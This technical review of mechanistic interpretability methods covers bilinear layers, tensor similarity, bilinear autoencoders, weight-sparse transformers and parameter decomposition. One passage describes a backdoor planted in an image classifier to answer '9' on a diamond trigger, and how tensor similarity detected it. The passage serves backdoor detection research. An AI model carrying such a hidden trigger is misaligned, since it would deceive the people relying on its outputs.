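The matrix Q is 1.5 times the identity, so any two perpendicular directions will serve as its eigenvectors. The eigenvectors therefore don't identify the three patterns. No decomposition of Q alone can recover them, because a layer built from two patterns would compute exactly the same output. Only evidence from the inputs could show that a, b and c are the meaningful directions, for example if real activations mostly lie along them. With just two overlapping patterns of equal strength, the eigenvectors are the direction halfway between them and the one perpendicular to it, so each eigenvector mixes the two patterns in superposition instead of matching either.

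Other output directions may separate patterns that one direction mixes, so the whole tensor can contain more information than a single Q. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor to avoid the perpendicularity constraint, but they have not tried it.

Even a single eigenvector can have several meanings. Because its dot product with the input is squared, its positive and negative parts can detect different things. In the earlier digit model, one eigenvector for the digit 1 represents 1s with two different slopes. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues predict that this mixing of meanings will be worse in language models, where inputs are sparse. For example, if each digit occupied only one quarter of the image, one eigenvector could hold an unrelated pattern in each quarter.

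The analysis also depends on data through the choice of output direction. In a deep model, this direction usually belongs to an SAE latent, which depends on the text used to train the SAE. One way to avoid this is to take the output directions that account for most of the tensor. In the digit classifier, this gave a direction that separates digits with strong vertical lines from those with horizontal ones. But these directions are also perpendicular, and they were no easier to interpret than the digits themselves. Another way is to start from the model's final answers and work backwards, using each layer's eigenvectors as output directions for the layer before. But if every step gives 300 eigenvectors, three layers give 27 million for a single answer, and the method does not cover attention.

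Data also determines which eigenvectors matter. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 4 contributes little if inputs almost never match it, just as large interference weights matter little when their latents are never active together. Two eigenvectors that inputs often match can also cancel each other. In the earlier model, the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responds most strongly to 4s, but a negative eigenvector detects the horizontal bar of the 4 and probably cancels that response.

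SAE features can label the inputs and outputs of a bilinear layer, and the weights then give the exact strength of each interaction between them, although the labels still have to come from activations.

### Comparing networks without inputs

Freedom from data is most useful when the question is whether two networks compute the same thing, because they can agree on every test input and differ elsewhere. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define a measure called tensor similarity for networks built only from sums and products:

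sim(A, B) = E[A(x) · B(x)] / √(E[‖A(x)‖²] E[‖B(x)‖²])

E is the average over random inputs whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed. For these networks, the average can be computed from the weights without sampling inputs. The similarity is 1 exactly when one network's output is always the same positive multiple of the other's, regardless of how their neurons are arranged. For example, x_1 x_2 and the first term of its eigendecomposition, ¼(x_1 + x_2)², have a similarity of about 0.58, so that term alone is a poor substitute for x_1 x_2.

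Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a trigger is present. They trained a classifier of house numbers to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images was still 81%. They then compared versions of the model saved before and after the backdoor went in. A larger gap in this table means that a measure separates the two groups more clearly:

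| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the answer "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity pointed to the affected answer without being given the trigger, but it required a version of the model from before the attack. Random inputs are also a choice of distribution, and an odd one for images, since they look like static. The measure could therefore give little weight to a difference that matters only on realistic images, and a lot to one that no realistic image would reveal.

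The same measure showed distinct stages in the training of a two-layer language model with attention but no softmax. The measure does not apply to most current models, because they use softmax and other non-polynomial functions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also say that their experiments are better at detecting a change than at finding the components responsible.

### Quadratic latents for ordinary models

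Bilinear autoencoders use similar mathematics on a language model that stays as it is. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace the usual latent, which reads one direction, with a quadratic one:

z_i = xᵀ W_i x

The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. A vector of 1,024 numbers has about a million such products, but the training error depends only on dot products, so the program never has to compute every product explicitly. The eigenvectors of W_i show which part of activation space a latent covers. A latent with two important eigenvectors can represent points on a circle, for which an ordinary SAE would need several latents. One of the autoencoder's latents arranges the first digits of years in a ring.

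*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of latent on a small Qwen 3.5 model. Latents made of a single squared direction reconstructed the activations worst, sparse combinations of such directions did better, and unrestricted quadratic latents did best. This order is expected because each kind can represent everything the one before it can. Most of the sparse combinations needed no more than about five dimensions, while the unrestricted latents used nearly all the available dimensions, so low-dimensional shapes appeared only when the design required them.

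When autoencoders differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty, their individual latents agreed by 15 to 50%, but the spaces those latents covered together agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same pattern in the unstable latents of ordinary SAEs. Dooms and colleagues conclude that it makes less sense to ask which dictionary is the true one than which is easiest to interpret. This is a problem for labelling weights, because the same weight would have different labels under two equally good dictionaries. So far, bilinear autoencoders describe activations at one point in the model, and no one has removed their latents to see what changes.

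### Training with almost no connections

OpenAI's approach reduces the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they keep only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually lower the share they keep, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

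A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many channels, which are the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues can therefore treat single neurons and channels as the features, without training a dictionary. Each connection is an actual weight in the model.

They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still perform the task when everything else was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Removing a circuit from the model badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

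The simplest circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

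Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, and also counted how many connections the parts they described have to the rest of the network:

| Task | Parts described | Connections to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right mark | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the task uses 9 |
| Close a flat or nested list | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 through parts left out |
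| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

They think someone could work out the first circuit without examples of the task, but doubt that this is possible for the other two. Sparse weights therefore don't yet give the kind of global description that virtual weights were supposed to provide.

The explanation of how the list circuit works correctly predicted a mistake, which is a good test of understanding. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

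The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, a wider model is more capable and easier to interpret. Superposition is weaker in the sparse models, but some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

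### Bridges to ordinary models

To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with bridges that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP sublayer. Each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's channels. Training rewards accurate translation and good predictions when a forward pass starts in one model and finishes in the other.

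In the quotation mark test, the researchers changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers chose both channels by hand. The tests show that the channels correspond to directions in the ordinary model, but they don't show that its weights connect those directions the way the sparse model's weights connect the channels, so bridged models are open to the same doubt as transcoders.

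### Circuits that pruning creates

The circuits may be small partly because of the search used to find them, as well as because of the sparse weights. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeats the method on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed.

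The author then set a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that serve other purposes. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that was negative for women's names in the pruned circuit and positive for men's names in the full model.

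Another task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the correct pronoun, in this case "him". The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and outputting the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits found this way failed whenever both names had the same gender, though the full model was right on 81% of those sentences.

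These failures concern the search, not the sparse training. The author had also replaced missing nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits than the averages Gao and colleagues used. The author later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, but with them even choosing a pronoun took about 100 nodes. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar problems there. A search that can remove any set of nodes can pick nodes whose effects cancel, so the commenter recommended testing circuits with random or adversarial choices of which nodes to remove.

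### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when a single weight matters across general text, which avoids the search for circuits. They set one MLP weight to zero, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and have a language model write short programs that describe the contexts of those tokens. For a program to count as a good description, restoring the weight only on the tokens the program picks out must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it on all other tokens must recover at most 25%. The program must also pick out no more than half of all tokens and keep working on new text.

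| Model | Share of sampled nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison. A single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which makes it harder to describe reliably, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the most important weights pass.

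A description that passes the test identifies when a weight matters, but not what the weight does. For example, one weight in the model trained on stories matters around words such as "called" and "shouted", but its description does not explain how it changes the next word. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models lack even this kind of short description, as do almost all weights in dense models. Individual weights are therefore poor units to label in a dense model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their test to the components of dense models once researchers have found a better way to divide the weights.

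## Adversarial parameter decomposition compared with transcoders

SAEs and transcoders are trained on a network's activations, which depend on the text as well as the network. Their latents can therefore reflect distinctions that are in the data but not in the weights. Stefan Heimersheim gives the example of a 2×2 matrix that multiplies every input by 5. A dictionary has one component for each input feature, so with a hundred features it would use a hundred components to describe this one operation.

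Heimersheim credits Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of parameter decomposition, with a reason to reject such a list. If a description has separate parts, removing one of them should correspond to some change in the network's weights. For this matrix no such change exists. Let three features lie along v_1, v_2 and v_3, at 120 degrees to one another, so that v_1 = −v_2 − v_3. Any matrix M that still multiplies v_2 and v_3 by 5 gives

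M v_1 = −5v_2 − 5v_3 = 5v_1

The first feature's component can't be removed while the other two stay. Shrinking each component from 5 to 10/3 makes the three add up to the right matrix, but an input along v_1 then gets only two-thirds of its output from its own component and the rest from the other two, so every input needs all three.

This makes mechanistic faithfulness testable. If a network has mechanisms A, B and C, there must be weights that perform A and B without C, weights that perform A alone, and so on. Parameter decomposition makes the stronger assumption that subtracting components from the original weights can produce all of these.

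### Broad and specific features

A dictionary can also go wrong when the network uses every direction in it. Bushnaq imagines a language model that represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read an attribute, such as furriness to predict that an animal will bother people with allergies.

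The animal features alone account for the whole activation vector, and so do the attribute features. Suppose an elephant is 0.8 units of size plus 0.6 units of tail length, or (0.8, 0.6). A dictionary that contains the elephant and both attributes, each at its true strength, reconstructs (1.6, 1.2), because it counts everything twice. Halving all the strengths corrects the reconstruction, but a circuit that reads only the elephant direction then appears to get half its input from the attributes. Leaving out one kind of feature doesn't help, because a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections if the dictionary contains only animals, and the elephant circuit has fifty if it contains only attributes.

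Bushnaq proposes splitting the weights first and then seeing which directions the pieces read and write. Newgas objected in a comment that a model that builds elephants entirely from attributes "has no fundamental notion of an elephant". If the model were trained further to learn the Scrabble score of each animal's name, new circuits might read a combination of attributes that includes the score, while old circuits would still read the combination without it. The label "elephant" would then fit only some of them. Bushnaq replied that directions can drift like this in any model, and that a good method should show two circuits reading related but different directions. That seems right, and it means a label describes what a particular piece of the weights reads. But the model is imaginary, so the argument does not show how often real networks work this way.

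### How VPD splits a matrix

In May 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues from the company Goodfire and the MATS research programme published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It has two predecessors from 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) made every component as large as the whole network, which took too many computing resources for large models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) needed fewer because it used rank-one matrices, which it tested by removing random combinations of them. Its developers had applied it mainly to toy models.

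VPD repeats these steps during training:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder: W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ. Subcomponent c reads the direction V_c and writes the direction U_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small.
2. Run a second network, the causal importance function, which gives each subcomponent a number g_c between 0 and 1 on each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it does not. The remainder always gets 0.
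3. Choose a number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, and multiply the subcomponent by m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c.
4. Run the model with these altered weights and measure the KL divergence from its original output.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce both the divergence and the number of subcomponents that count as important.

A subcomponent with g_c = 1 keeps its full strength whatever r_c is, while one with g_c = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. VPD chooses some r_c values at random and others by gradient ascent, which searches for the values that damage the output most. This adversarial search is VPD's main addition to SPD.

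The minimality loss sums |g_c|^p over all subcomponents and tokens to keep the number of important subcomponents low. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.01 therefore adds 0.0001 to the loss at the start and about 0.16 at the end, so the loss gradually becomes more like a count of the importances above zero.

That loss does not favor separating two unrelated circuits that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in earlier decompositions, where a subcomponent performed one computation when the input pointed along its read direction and a different one when it pointed the opposite way. The eigenvectors of bilinear layers have the same ambiguity. VPD therefore adds a penalty of s log₂(1 + s), where s is roughly the number of tokens in a batch on which a subcomponent is important. The penalty is 25.4 for one subcomponent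 that is important on eight tokens, but totals 18.6 for two that are important on four tokens each.

### Why every combination has to work

Suppose a weight of 5 multiplies its input whatever the text is about. A false decomposition could split it into a component of 5 for texts about cats, another 5 for texts about dogs, and a remainder of −5. On a text about cats, the cat component alone gives the right output. But if the dog component is also on, the output is 10 times the input, and if the remainder is on instead, the output is zero. VPD's training penalises this decomposition because turning on the supposedly irrelevant parts changes the output.

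The same test rules out a decomposition with one component for every training example, which would reproduce the model's outputs without describing its computation. It also detects parts that cancel each other out. Removing only one of them changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important.

Passing the test would let researchers combine explanations of separate behaviours. If one set of subcomponents closes brackets and another predicts pronouns, a network that contains both sets should still do both.

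Complete robustness is too strict a requirement, however, because of how superposition works. Circuits that a text does not need still add interference, but their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. An adversarial search can prevent this by removing only the negative contributions. With 1,000 contributions of 0.01, the total then rises from about 0.3 to about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this effect by making the search reuse its choices. In evaluation, the search uses one set of r_c for a whole batch of texts. In training, each position in the batch keeps its own set from one batch to the next, with three small updates each time. This restricts the search mostly to faults that recur across texts. It is still an open question how robust a decomposition needs to be.

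### How much of the model the subcomponents recover

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on general text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices and left out the embeddings. The trained decomposition uses about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 are important on each token.

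The table shows the model's loss with different versions of the weights. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

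The subcomponents add up to nearly the whole model, but the few that VPD selects on each token leave out much of what the model learned late in training.

The adversarial test, which searches for harmful ways to remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents, is harder. The KL divergence from the original output is 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Some removals therefore make the model far worse than uniform guessing, which would give at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they expect better search methods to help.

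### Accuracy compared with transcoders

For the comparison, the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once, either with VPD's important subcomponents or with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. Counting the active parts fairly is difficult because a transcoder latent for this model has 1,536 numbers, while an MLP subcomponent has 3,840 and covers only one of the layer's two matrices. VPD raised the loss less than both kinds of transcoder at the same sparsity, whether the researchers counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or total parameters.

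This first comparison favours VPD, because it trains on the model's final output and transcoders usually train on each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained transcoders on the final output. They did so in three ways: with every transcoder reading the original model's activations, with each reading activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders, and with only one MLP replaced at a time. They then tested the transcoders under conditions other than those used in training. These are the increases in loss for per-layer transcoders:

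| Training condition | Tested under the same condition | Tested under another |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with earlier errors |
| Activations with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, with original activations |
| One MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four replaced |

VPD's increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 under all three conditions. Transcoders can therefore be more accurate than VPD when they are tested the way they were trained. But their large losses under other conditions show that they partly learn to compensate for one another's errors, which the original MLPs never have to do.

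VPD's stability is less surprising given that its training already alters random subsets of the matrices, which covers conditions like these. The comparison doesn't include a transcoder trained under a mixture of conditions, which would be a stronger competitor. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested interpretability by asking a language model to pick out the one passage in which a subcomponent or latent is inactive from several in which it is active. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output. Without that cutoff, VPD scored much worse. The cutoff seems fair, because dropping those small importances barely changes the model's loss.

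### Feature splitting and repeated runs

As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace one that represented a broad pattern. This effect, called feature splitting, makes it hard to say how many features a model has. VPD should be less prone to it for the same reason that the cat and dog components failed. If several narrow subcomponents each do the job of a broad one, switching on an extra one spoils the output.

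Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD used about the same number of subcomponents when given half, one, two or four times the usual number. All four runs used between about 6,500 and 7,000, counting those active at least once per million tokens, with similar accuracy and sparsity. With transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary as its size increased from 4,000 latents to 32,000.

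They also looked for write directions that split between runs, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents between the smallest and largest VPD runs. The VPD result is weaker than it seems, because a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, and VPD's subcomponents often lack good matches even between runs of the same size.

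A test with different random seeds shows the problem. For each direction in one run, the team found the most similar direction in another and averaged the results:

| Method | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.61 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.44 |
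| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |

The similarity between VPD runs is well above its level at the random starting point, which is about 0.13 for the read and write directions and 0.01 for the matrices. Still, two runs often divide the same weights differently. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Repeatability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since two transcoders can find the same latents just from seeing the same text. But if several decompositions are equally good, labels from one run may not apply to another, as with bilinear autoencoders.

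### What a subcomponent reads and writes

To label a subcomponent, Bushnaq and colleagues collect up to 30 passages in which its importance exceeds 0.1. They add lists of the tokens on which it is important and the tokens that the decomposed model predicts there. A language model then writes a label of about eight words. The predicted tokens are indirect evidence about the write direction, because they also depend on the rest of the decomposed model.

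A subcomponent also has two kinds of activity, which can suggest different labels. Its activation, V_c · x multiplied by the length of U_c, measures how strongly the input matches V_c. Its causal importance measures whether the model's output depends on the result. One subcomponent in the second layer's query matrix, which helps determine which earlier tokens each token attends to, has a high activation on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain". But it is usually important only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem".

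The weights explain why. A query affects attention only if it meets a matching key on an earlier token. Splitting both matrices into subcomponents turns a head's attention score into a sum over pairs, much like the one that Kamath and colleagues obtained from SAE latents:

score = Σ_c Σ_k (x_q · V_c)(U_c · U_k)(V_k · x_k)

Here c runs over query subcomponents, k runs over key subcomponents, and x_q and x_k are the vectors of the two tokens. The middle factor is fixed except for a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The linking-verb query interacts most strongly with two keys, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". A label based on causal importance would therefore describe the whole construction, even though the query's read direction detects only the verb.

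This treatment of attention is an advantage over transcoders, whose graphs usually freeze the attention patterns. The second layer uses only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, giving 720 possible pairs. Most of them span several heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on more than 96% of tokens, together direct attention to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed that query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them.

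### Tracing a prediction

To follow a computation through all the layers, the team builds a graph for a single prompt. The strength of the connection from subcomponent s to subcomponent t is

(∂a_t/∂a_s)* · a_s · g_s

where a is the product V · x, and the star means that the derivative leaves out paths through other subcomponents. The team then searches for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts the right word when an adversarial search varies the rest.

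After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The graph for this prediction contains 150 subcomponents. One of its two main paths carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. Removing the final subcomponent on that path changed the top prediction to "his". The other path responds to the verb and raises the probability of object pronouns.

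Without the adversarial search, the same procedure finds a graph of only six subcomponents, which seems to do better than the model itself:

| Treatment of the other subcomponents | "her" with 6 subcomponents | "her" with 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six are enough to produce "her" only when nothing else competes with them. The smaller graph is easy to read, but it omits the parts that suppress other predictions. Pruning had the same weakness in weight-sparse models.

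A prompt with an open angle bracket shows more directly that testing a graph with everything outside it turned off can miss subcomponents that matter. The full model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547, and removing a group of attention subcomponents reduces this to 0.015. Removing the same group from the graph leaves the probability near 1 if everything outside the graph is off, but reduces it to 0.021 under the adversarial search.

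The graphs still do not fully explain the computation. A derivative multiplied by an activation measures the size of an influence on one prompt, but not how MLP neurons combine several inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how much the subcomponents in W_in interact at the neurons, and found that most pairs interact weakly, while a few subcomponents interact with almost all the others. Some nodes also have more than one meaning. For example, a subcomponent on the gender path is important for female names and for women more generally, but also in unrelated contexts, including scientific ones.

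### Rewriting emoticons

A label for a piece of the weights should make it possible to predict what happens when someone changes that piece. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the third layer's W_out that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction U with a vector w that raises the probability of the letter "o":

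W′ = W − U Vᵀ + w Vᵀ

The edited model tends to complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o". The read direction meant what its label suggested, and the edit needed no further training.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to a weight matrix. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed the tokens around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples was better on both measures. The adapters also relied on VPD, because the team used the subcomponent's causal importance to find the training examples. The team says it chose the task because the model had subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that a subcomponent's label can be accurate enough to act on, but it doesn't show how many of the other labels are that accurate.

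### The network that selects the subcomponents

The causal importance function is itself a transformer that nobody has interpreted. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also attends to the text in both directions, so its output for one token can depend on later words that the model being explained has not yet processed.

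VPD's selection step only sets the strengths of subcomponents, and the model's own architecture computes the output, but the selection itself can carry information. If VPD trained only for good predictions from the selected subcomponents, it could score almost perfectly, but the scores would mean little, as the six-part graph for "her" suggests. The adversarial loss guards against this by requiring a selection to still work when other subcomponents are turned back on. This protection depends on the decomposition's robustness, which fails under a longer adversarial search.

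The automatic labels are another weak point. For example, they did not show that some query subcomponents respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text. VPD finds the directions without a dictionary, so it provides no list of features for checking a label or breaking a mixed direction into parts.

The model is also small, although much larger than the toy models used in APD and SPD. Its second layer uses only 848 subcomponents, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the other layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues call its decomposition "somewhat pathological". Most of their detailed examples of attention come from that layer.

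### Many computations in one small layer

A commenter on SPD doubted that this kind of method could handle a layer that performs more computations than it has dimensions. The commenter argued that if several computations use the same weights, the components should add up to more than the original matrix, as they do in Heimersheim's example, and that requiring them to add up exactly to the original would force the method to return the whole matrix as one block.

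One of SPD's developers replied that superposition does not require this. In the known theoretical constructions, the separate circuits' weights do add up to the network's weights. The circuits interfere because one circuit's weights respond slightly to another's activations. A 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 weights, so it can hold more than 100 circuits, but no more than 10,000. The nonlinearity after W_in can also reveal separate parts that a purely linear layer would not have.

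The developer conceded more about W_out, acknowledging that in these constructions, giving each circuit its own piece of W_out adds a lot of noise, so the best W_out is often a single transformation that all circuits share. The commenter thought a method would be missing something if it could not split W_out by the results that W_out writes. VPD's results ease this worry somewhat, since the subcomponents for emoticons and closing angle brackets are in W_out.

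The 24 matrices each have rank at most 768, so their singular value decompositions could use up to 18,432 components in total. VPD uses about 10,000. Some matrices may still have more subcomponents than dimensions, but these totals are not evidence that any do.

Another commenter suggested a clearer test case, an MLP that recognises more word pairs than it has dimensions. The developer expected one component for each pair. Pairs such as "social security" would make a good test because some transcoders have latents for many of them, while individual neurons don't correspond to single pairs. If VPD found a separate subcomponent for each pair, it would show that dividing the original weights can give components as specific as those in a dictionary.

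## Weight components tied to the features they read and write

VPD first splits the weights into components, then labels each component from the texts on which it matters. Dictionary features come with fairly good labels but aren't tied to particular weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduces Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which trains weight components and dictionary features together so that each component has its own feature from the start. ASPD is the most direct attempt so far to label parts of the weights with features.

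A matrix has infinitely many decompositions, and the weights alone do not favour one. The argument for tying weight components to features is that activations could narrow the choice, because they show what information is present whenever a component is in use.

### Read effects and write effects

As in VPD, component c of a matrix W reads a direction v_c, writes a direction u_c and has a gate g_c on each token. The components reconstruct the matrix's output as

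ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Suppose an SAE describes the residual stream near the matrix by features with activations a_1 to a_F. If the features lie after the matrix, the write effect of component c on feature i is the change in the feature when the component's gate goes to zero:

write effect = a_i − a_i(with g_c = 0)

If the features lie before the matrix, the read effect is the change in the gate when the feature goes to zero:

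read effect = g_c − g_c(with a_i = 0)

For example, suppose a component with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2) is on for the input (3, 1). It writes 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6). Suppose other components add (0, ½) and a later feature has the activation ReLU(y_2 − 1), where y_2 is the second output coordinate. The feature's activation is 5.5 with the component and 0 without it, so the write effect is 5.5. If the component is on only because an earlier feature is on, that feature's read effect is 1.

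Ideally, each component would have large effects on only a few features, or depend on only a few. Cao and colleagues express this as a loss:

L_ground = L_c + λ/(CF) · E[ (1/T) Σ_t Σ_i Σ_c |A_ic| ]

A_ic is the read or write effect for feature i and component c. C and F are the numbers of components and features, and the average is over the T tokens of each text. L_c represents the decomposition's other requirements, which are needed because components that did nothing would have no effects. The second term resembles the Jacobian penalty of Farnik and colleagues, but uses complete removals instead of derivatives.

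Cao and colleagues think training on this loss would take too much compute. With 36,864 components and as many features, there are about 1.4 billion pairs. That count somewhat overstates the compute needed, because removing anything already inactive has no effect. With 32 components active per token, 32 removals would cover all the write effects. But each removal requires another run of the feature encoder, at every token and every training step.

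### One latent as feature and gate

ASPD avoids the removals by giving the matrix one component for each dictionary feature and pairing component c with feature c. A single encoder maps a residual stream vector r to a sparse list of latents. The strength of latent c is the activation of feature c, and the gate of component c is 1 when that latent is on and 0 when it is off.

Training minimises the sum of two errors, each scaled by the variance of its target. The activation loss compares r with a reconstruction from the latents, as in an ordinary SAE. The internal loss compares the matrix's output Wx with ŷ. The encoder enforces sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch so that an average of 32 are active per token. The internal loss gives the components a training signal at the matrix itself, whereas VPD's main signal must propagate back from the model's final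 output through every later layer.

The stream vector r comes from before the sublayer for the query, key and value matrices and for both MLP matrices. For the attention output matrix, which Cao and colleagues call O, it comes from after the attention sublayer, because attention has already mixed information from other tokens by the time O acts. Components of O therefore have a feature on their output side, and all other components have one on their input side. This link is indirect for W_out, because its components read patterns over neurons while their features describe the stream before W_in.

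Much of the pairing is true by construction. When feature c is on, setting its latent to zero switches off component c's gate and no others, so the table of read effects is perfectly sparse regardless of what training finds. Read effects also measure only whether a component is on, so by definition a component can have a read effect of 1 from a feature whose strength doesn't affect the value it passes on. For example, suppose feature c lies along (1, 0) and its component has v_c = (0, 1). On the input (3, 2), the feature is on, so the gate is 1 and the component passes on the value 2. Doubling the feature's strength changes the input to (6, 2), but the component still passes on 2.

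For O, the shared latent guarantees less, because no term in the loss makes u_c point along feature c. The component could be active whenever the feature is active but write in a different direction. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a component's read or write direction fits its label.

### Transcoders and gated MLPs in the same form

A transcoder is a special case of this scheme. Let the encoder read the matrix's own input, so that r = x, drop the activation loss, and use the encoder row of each latent as its component's read direction. The gate is then 1 exactly when v_c · x is positive, and gate times reading is just ReLU(v_c · x):

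ŷ = Σ_c ReLU(v_c · x) u_c

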